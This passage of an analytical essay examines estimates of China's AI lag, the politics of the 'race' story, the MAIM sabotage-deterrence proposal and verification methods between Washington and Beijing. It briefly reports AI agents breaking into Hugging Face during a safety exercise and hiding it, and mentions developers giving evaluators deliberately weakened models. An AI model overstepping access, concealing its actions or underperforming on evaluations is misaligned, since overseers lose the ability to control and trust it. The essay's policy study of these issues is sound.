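Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. He blamed export controls, Chinese chip technology that was still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, not a measurement, and it is plausible if the crackdown works. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic thinks its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

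The next day, Gul (2026) argued in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading developers, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead. If he is right, foreign observers are more likely to miss a programme, because the next important model could come from a company they are not watching, as DeepSeek's did. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated China's lag at about six and a half months.

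| Source | Date | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Released models, many tests | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Released models, 16 tests | About 8 months |
| Barry | 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| ChinaTalk | 2026 | Epoch AI's average, plus two months for unreleased American models | About 9 months |
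| Mint | October 2026 | Leading models on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Released models, dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |

This table does not rule out a secret Chinese model as good as the best American one. Computing power is a better guide to how likely such a model is. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP expected this to give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power. It thought distillation halved that lead.

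The remaining six and a half months are close to the lag in released models, so there is no discrepancy to suggest a hidden Chinese programme. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because evidence about distillation is scarce and the lag in released models was already well known. But a secret project would need chips from the same limited supply, which makes a large hidden Chinese lead unlikely. China could still have an unreleased model a few months better than its public ones.

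### Is Beijing racing?

Knowing how far China lags in AI would not reveal how determined it is. Americans disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

Those who think China is competing for the lead in AI can point to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Anthropic says that Beijing has since spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

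Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Beijing cares more about getting existing AI into factories, offices and public services than about AGI. China's most detailed national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Transformer also found no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state project.

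Chinese developers have also raised much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may reflect limited resources as much as unwillingness to spend. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer chips and less capital. Even a government that badly wanted AGI would promote cheap, practical uses of AI if it could not get enough chips, and it might change its priorities if it later got them.

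Secrecy makes it hard to rule out either interpretation. People who believe in a race can argue that no government would publish its plan for a decisive weapon, and sceptics can answer that there may be nothing to publish. But some missing signs are stronger evidence than others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret crash programme to build AGI. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that official plans would mention such a programme, finding no mention should lower the estimate to 18 per cent. Gathering the country's best chips for a single project would be harder to hide. If outsiders had a 70 per cent chance of noticing it, finding no sign of it should lower the estimate from 20 to 7 per cent.

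Even a government that puts adoption first may alarm its rivals. Anthropic also cites the AI+ Initiative, but as evidence that China could gain an advantage by using slightly weaker models faster and more widely. So the two sides disagree partly about what China wants and partly about what would be dangerous.

The evidence here about how Chinese officials and analysts interpret American programmes is thin. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the announcement of Mythos Preview, that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". That suggests alarm, but it is one person's comment, and Anthropic chose it to support its own argument. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration declared in the first line of a newly published plan that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant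 at a conference in Shanghai at the time complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Neither remark shows what China's leaders believe or what their intelligence agencies tell them.

### Qian's account of American anxiety

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, tried to explain in ChinaTalk why Americans keep fearing that China is winning when tests keep showing it behind. She argued that they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and treat single examples as representative. She calls the result the "but China" bundle, a collection of claims that people use to oppose any regulation that might slow American AI.

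The bundle has six parts: three inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data) and three outcomes (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). Qian argues that many of these have little effect on who builds the most capable model, and that the claims about them are often misleading.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power is no use for AI without advanced chips. She also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker argument because a data centre needs spare power nearby.

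Qian disputes the common assumption that a large population under surveillance gives Chinese developers a data advantage. Qian argues that developers in both countries begin training on much the same internet, where only about 1.1 per cent of the content is in Chinese. Popular Chinese apps do not share their data. The later stages of training need specialised material that ordinary records of people's behaviour cannot easily supply, and Chinese developers still buy some of it.

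On talent, she cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 still did. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it does not measure how many younger researchers never left China. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of China's top AI researchers are staying to work there.

Qian is most persuasive about the difference between resources and capability. People who point to China's power stations are inferring capability from a visible resource, much as analysts once estimated Soviet bomber production from the size of a factory. She is less persuasive when she treats talk of China "catching up" as inconsistent with its being behind, since a country that is seven months behind can be either closing the gap or falling further back. Her argument also relies on tests of released models, so it cannot rule out a secret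 Chinese advantage, although the shortage of chips makes one less plausible.

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should widen its lead so that it would feel safer slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, better estimates of the gap will not change policy.

### Who gains from the race story

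Transformer argues that American companies spread the idea of a race with China because it served their interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a proposed Californian law on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited China to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

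One story resembles the warnings arms manufacturers gave before the First World War. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The companies wanted different policies, however. Anthropic called for tight controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Both appealed to competition with China, which suggests that the idea was already persuasive in Washington and that each company fitted it to its own interests. Transformer shows that companies used competition with China to lobby, but it is much harder to show how far the lobbying changed the beliefs of officials, who also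 had China's 2017 plan to worry about.

Transformer discloses a possible conflict of interest of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research centres that, according to Transformer, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China. An interested party may still be right, however. In the naval scare of 1909, Sir Trevor Dawson's firm, Vickers, stood to gain from alarm about German shipbuilding, but he was right that the Schichau yard had started a battleship early.

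### Why a small lead might justify alarm

Anthropic argues that even a real American lead of several months is too small. If a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses. Anthropic also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it believes would improve safety talks with China.

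Qian quotes a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. By this reasoning, uncertainty about the lead is a reason to hurry. If the lead could be anywhere from one month to 13, a government determined not to lose it can safely give up only one month.

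The argument depends on Chinese developers keeping up their pace when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk doubts that they would, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. The race models of 2013 to 2023 partly support Anthropic, since a leader with a large advantage can take more precautions. But the leader has to know its advantage is large. If American officials cannot tell a three-month lead from a nine-month one, or assume the worst whenever they are unsure, they may keep skipping precautions after the lead has grown. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Others might see the same lead as time to spend on safety.

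### How far the missile gap is a guide

Some features of the missile gap have returned. Analysts again estimate a rival's strength from its resources, and companies and officials favour the estimates that suit their budgets or policies. China Daily's claim of a record-low gap is a milder version of Khrushchev's boasts about mass-produced missiles. American companies now withhold the models that would show how far ahead they are, much as Eisenhower withheld the U-2 photographs that could have calmed the missile-gap debate.

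The likely error about Chinese AI today is much smaller than the error about Soviet missiles. The CIA's August 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. Most current estimates put China's lag in AI at between four and nine months, and anyone can download many of the Chinese models and see that they work. Americans in 1960 also feared falling behind a country they were well ahead of, whereas most people in the present debate accept that the United States leads and disagree about how much, for how long and whether it matters.

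Satellites settled the missile gap debate because analysts could count launchers in the photographs. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show how good the models inside it are, and a new release can make an accurate estimate obsolete within weeks. Analysts have much better evidence about released models than they had about Soviet missiles in 1960, but they can't expect a source comparable to the Corona satellites for unreleased ones.

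The comparison is a good reason to ask who gains from an estimate and how much of it rests on evidence, but it does not justify assuming that the present alarm is false. American analysts made a similar assumption in the 1960s, and their next forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low.

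## 2025 and 2026: proposals that depend on seeing a rival's AI programme

Misjudging a rival's AI programme becomes more dangerous if a government has threatened to attack any programme that gets too far ahead. In March 2025 three Americans proposed using such threats to keep the peace: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

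### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state tries to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), a rival will disable the project before it succeeds. A state that alone had superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that left its rivals helpless. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten a rival's survival. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

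Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of possible actions. A state would begin by spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings. It could then secretly corrupt the training process or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes come near the top, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim might mistake secret sabotage for bad luck. The sabotage would then delay the project without deterring the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side to know that the other is ready to use sabotage.

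They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Under MAIM, a government has to recognise a dangerous project early enough to act before it is finished. Nuclear deterrence depends less on observation, because a government would usually know that it was under nuclear attack. Sabotaging an unfinished project is a preventive attack, and in Debs and Monteiro's model the risk of war depends on how well the attacker can detect the rival's investment.

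### What observers could get wrong

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold criticised MAIM on this point in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He argued from DeepSeek that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, and he raised three other problems. Progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone has understood them. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced AI, as are others in Europe and China, and that is a lot for any intelligence service to follow. Spying that reveals a rival's progress can also reveal how to copy it, so each side has reason to treat the other's spying as theft.

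Arnold imagined China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service. Washington might mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence and begin its sabotage plan. He also thought China could observe its rival more easily, because American laboratories guarded their secrets badly while Chinese companies had close ties to an authoritarian state. If so, American officials would have to guess more than Chinese ones, and would probably make more mistakes of both kinds.

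The threat of sabotage also gives a state reason to look weak as it nears superintelligence, whereas Khrushchev gained by exaggerating his missile force. Arnold expected such a state to spread false information that understated its progress. Its rivals would know it had this motive, so signs of weakness would reassure them less. MAIM could therefore produce both more missed programmes and more false alarms.

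### How many alarms would be right

Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms if few suspected projects were decisive, meaning that they would give their owner an overwhelming advantage. Suppose that 5 per cent are decisive, and that monitoring flags 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. Of every 1,000 suspected projects, it would flag 40 of the 50 decisive ones and 95 of the 950 others. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be correct.

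The table shows what happens if the monitoring improves.

| Monitoring | Decisive projects flagged (of 50) | Other projects flagged (of 950) | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flags 96% of decisive projects | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| Flags only 2% of other projects | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Needs two independent warnings | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

Catching more of the decisive projects hardly makes an alarm more reliable, because the number of false alarms stays the same. Ruling out harmless projects helps much more. Waiting for a second warning also helps, but it takes time and raises the number of decisive projects missed from ten to 18. The last row assumes that the two warnings are independent, which they would not be if both came from the same shipment of chips.

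The 5 per cent is an assumption, because there are no past superintelligence projects from which to estimate the true figure. With the original monitoring, about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of suspected projects were decisive, and about 67 per cent if 20 per cent were.

A government might reasonably act on an alarm that is probably false. When 30 per cent of alarms are correct, sabotage does less harm on average than doing nothing if missing a decisive project would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as sabotaging a harmless one. A hack that delays a cloud service for a week more plausibly meets that condition than a missile strike on a nuclear power does, so the lower steps of the ladder are easier to justify. But the attacker does not control how the victim will react. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t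 work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

### Critics and a reply

Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would know when to act. A developer can approach superintelligence gradually, without any single step that obviously justifies an attack. It might spread its training over many sites or move underground. Wildeford and Delaney suggested that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by hardening its data centres, threatening massive retaliation and making its progress difficult to judge. That policy would make a rival more likely to miss a real programme, and would also give it more reason to imagine one that didn't exist.

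Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had raised some of these doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, whereas if it carries on it may finish first. It therefore has little to lose by carrying on, unless the sabotage does further damage.

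Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but argued that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because a government that has prepared cyberattacks and announced when it would use them will be under pressure to carry them out after a false alarm, while one with no plans for sabotage may respond by buying more chips.

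They had a better answer to the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAIM only requires that a developer expect its project to fail. A state does not have to survive an attack and retaliate, and the victim does not have to know who attacked it. They added that even a determined rival would have to spend money on protection, which would leave less for research.

Critics also disagreed with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long an intelligence recursion would take. David Abecassis had argued that it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja said most projections were for months to years. If spies needed three months to recognise a recursion and their government needed two more to decide and act, sabotage would come in time if the recursion took a year, but not if it took four months.

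Hendrycks and Khoja also thought that a rival would confirm its hostile aims if it hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate. But companies have ordinary reasons to protect their data centres, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges governments to keep model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, away from terrorists. The Admiralty made a similar mistake in 1909, when it had an innocent explanation for the early German contracts but settled on a hostile one.

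### What agreed monitoring would show

Hendrycks and Khoja thought the threat of sabotage could push states towards verification, in which a rival agrees to have its claims checked. Wildeford and Delaney also mentioned better verification as one way to make an agreement possible. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Whether it exists | What it could expose to spies |
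|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Compute used in declared runs | Undeclared runs, more efficient methods | In EU law, for regulators | Timing and scale of projects |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips | Undeclared sites, quality of the models | Not between the US and China | Layout and weak points |
| Location checks on chips | Where known chips are | What the chips are doing | As optional software | A map of possible targets |
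| Records kept by chips | Whether a large training run took place | Unregistered chips, capability | As a research proposal | Size and design of models |
| Satellites | Buildings, power and cooling | Chip types, models | Yes | Little that is not already visible |
| Outside evaluators | Capability of the models they test | Models the developer withholds | Within some countries | Weights, methods and security flaws |

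European Union law requires developers to notify regulators when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations. In October 2023 President Biden set an American reporting threshold of 10^26, but Trump cancelled it in January 2025. Neither rule gave rival governments any information. Even a treaty with the lower threshold would have given no warning of DeepSeek V3, which took about a third of that much compute to train. Outsiders would also find the reports hard to check, because an analyst who had to guess the number of chips and their utilisation in a 90-day run could easily arrive at figures on both sides of 10^26.

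Inspectors inside a data centre could count its chips and identify their type. The wiring would give them some idea of what the chips were for, because training one large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips. But reasoning models like R1 learn partly by generating huge numbers of answers, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors might therefore struggle to tell a dangerous project from a popular chatbot, the distinction that matters most in the false-alarm calculation.

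A location check times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server to limit how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore no more than 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since a poor connection could also cause it. In late 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software to check a chip's location. Earlier that year China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden access for outsiders, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials may see a location check that reassures Washington as a way for a foreign power to track or disable China's computers.

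The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should also occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with the developer's account of its work. The sample could be small, because if 2 per cent of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. An incomplete register of chips is a much greater weakness, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about and so many have been smuggled into China.

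Satellites can observe a rival's sites without its consent. In their arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A similar promise about large data centres would make their construction and cooling easier to track.

Outside evaluators come closest to measuring capability. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American government test important new models before release. An evaluator inside a laboratory could also test models that the company did not plan to release and ask how the company used them. But a developer that wanted to look weak could hide its best model or provide a version made to perform badly. Agreeing to tests by its own government also does not commit a company to admitting testers from a rival government, who might leave with its trade secrets.

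### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rival states often refuse inspections even when both sides would gain from limiting their arms. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack, and often no inspection can do both.

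Suppose two rivals are competing for something worth 1. An agreement to limit AI training would save each side 0.1, but inspectors must have a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation to discourage cheating. If inspections that thorough would expose weaknesses and leave the host 0.15 worse off, it will refuse them. It would accept lighter inspections that left it 0.05 worse off, but if these catch only 40 per cent of violations, both sides have a reason to cheat. An agreement needs a method that catches at least 75 per cent of violations and leaves the host less than 0.1 worse off.

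Iraq after the Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had weapons programmes to hide, but it also feared that inspectors would help the United States attack the regime. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Many of the targets that the United States and Britain had bombed the month before belonged to the forces protecting Saddam. American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, though he would have had a reason to obstruct them even if he had no weapons to hide.

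Hendrycks and colleagues compare mutual observation of AI projects to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. Eisenhower first proposed such flights in July 1955, eight days after the Moscow air show that made the Soviet bomber force look large. Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The flights would have given the Americans better target maps and shown them how few bombers the Soviets had. States signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and the United States and Russia have since withdrawn.

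AI may be harder to inspect safely than aircraft. An inspector cannot take away a bomber, but someone with access to a model's weights can copy them in full, and a brief look at a new training method may be enough to reproduce it. A data centre inspector would record details, such as the power supply and cooling, that a saboteur would also want. MAIM makes this problem worse, because under it a state would have to open its data centres to a rival that has announced that it is ready to disable them.

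Arms-control inspectors have sometimes checked one fact while seeing little else. Under the New START treaty of 2010, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI system could similarly examine a developer's code and commands on the spot, then report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Arnold objects that a deterrence system should not rely on tools that do not exist, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe the later research on verification as promising but still at an early stage.

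Such a tool would also need an owner both sides trusted. The host would fear that a foreign inspection system might secretly copy its work, and the other side that the host had tampered with the system. Because the system would give a verdict without showing the evidence, a developer wrongly accused of a violation could clear itself only by revealing the secrets it was supposed to protect.

### Signals a state can send alone

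A state can also try to reassure a rival without an agreement. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples for each of Quek's four kinds of costly signal, but a foreign government could see far more of some than of others. A public promise to test models is easy to observe but also easy to break. A large testing centre is a visible expense, though its owner could still rush a model into use without testing it properly. CSET's examples of installment costs include lasting verification schemes and tools to account for the chips in data centres. A rival could learn a lot from these, but only if it were allowed to read the records. CSET lists investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, and outsiders could hardly observe that investment.

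In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but outsiders could not check whether it did. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the research team had never received that much. A foreign government would have had even less chance of checking than OpenAI's own customers.

CSET also discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until a competitor had released a similar chatbot, and treated it as a sign that Anthropic would give up business to avoid encouraging a race. But a rival government may see a withheld model as either restraint or concealment. The United States faces the same ambiguity with the models its companies withheld in 2026.

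A state would send a clearer signal by giving up something its rival can already observe. It might stop work on a large data centre and leave the cooling equipment uninstalled. Satellites would show the idle site, and the money already spent would make the pause costly. The rival would still have to rule out a shortage of chips or power as the reason for the pause, and it could not see whether the developer had moved the work elsewhere.

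### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to discuss some of these problems directly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on AI during trade consultations, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the leaders' meeting led to a continuing dialogue, with the next session due by November.

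ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of talks on AI. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both describe nearly the same plan, in which the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or a duty to declare training runs.

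On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This could make later evaluations more comparable without revealing how good either side's models are, because they can share tests without sharing the results.

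The incident channel could prevent a different kind of false alarm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If agents from one country broke into a hospital or power company in the other, the victim might assume that a government had ordered it. A quick warning through the channel could help officials tell an accident from an attack.

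Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and protect sensitive information, since an honest report might reveal what an unreleased model could do. A government could also launch an attack and use the channel to report it as an accident.

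Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

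Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI is a weak signal of restraint. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it, so either leader could later dispute what he had promised. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published Biden and Xi's shared view that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even an observer in the command post might find compliance hard to judge, because an officer who approves every recommendation a computer makes is still technically involved in the decision.

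Meanwhile, the two governments were making each other's compute harder to track. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that new chip restrictions would test the improved relations. The rules may slow Chinese developers, but they may also lead some of them to leave foreign cloud companies, which keep customer records, and turn to smugglers, who have strong reasons to avoid keeping any.

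The dialogue's next round was planned for the 27th, apparently of November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, but there seems to be no public account of whether it took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common rules of that kind would do little to cover models that developers never release. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

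### Which errors the proposals would reduce

Each proposal tends to reduce one kind of error while giving observers new ways to make the other.

| Proposal | Error it could reduce | Error it might increase |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Missed programmes, because states would watch each other more closely | Both kinds, because rivals would hide more and observers would trust less |
| Reports of training runs | False alarms about declared projects | Missed programmes, if officials assume the reports are complete |
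| Data centre inspections | False alarms about ordinary sites | Missed programmes at undeclared sites |
| Chip-based checks | Missed programmes that use registered chips | False alarms when a chip fails or loses its connection |
| Satellites | Missed programmes at large sites | False alarms about ordinary data centres |
| Outside evaluators | Both kinds, for the models they test | Missed programmes, if a developer hides its best model |
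| Costly signals | False alarms about a state's intentions | Missed programmes, if the restraint is a pretence |
| Incident channel | False alarms after an accident | Missed attacks that the sender calls accidents |

Satellites and inspectors can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Satellites can find large sites that a state has not declared, and inspectors can then establish what the sites contain. Satellites alone would flag many harmless data centres as suspect, and inspectors alone would see only what the host had declared. Neither would reveal a small project built on better algorithms, as many people understood DeepSeek to be.

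The harm from an error also depends on what a government does with the information. A false alarm might lead only to an awkward call on the incident channel, but under MAIM it could lead to an attack. A missed programme is worse for a state that relies on sabotage than for one with other defences. Accurate information also carries risks, since the race models suggest that two developers who learn they are nearly level may take fewer precautions.

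The most feasible proposals reveal the least about capability. Satellite monitoring already works and an incident channel needs little trust, but neither can show how good a secret model is. Evaluators with full access could, but a state would have to expose its most valuable work to a rival's evaluators. It has the most reason to refuse when its lead is large or when it fears attack, which is also when its rival most needs to know how good its models are.
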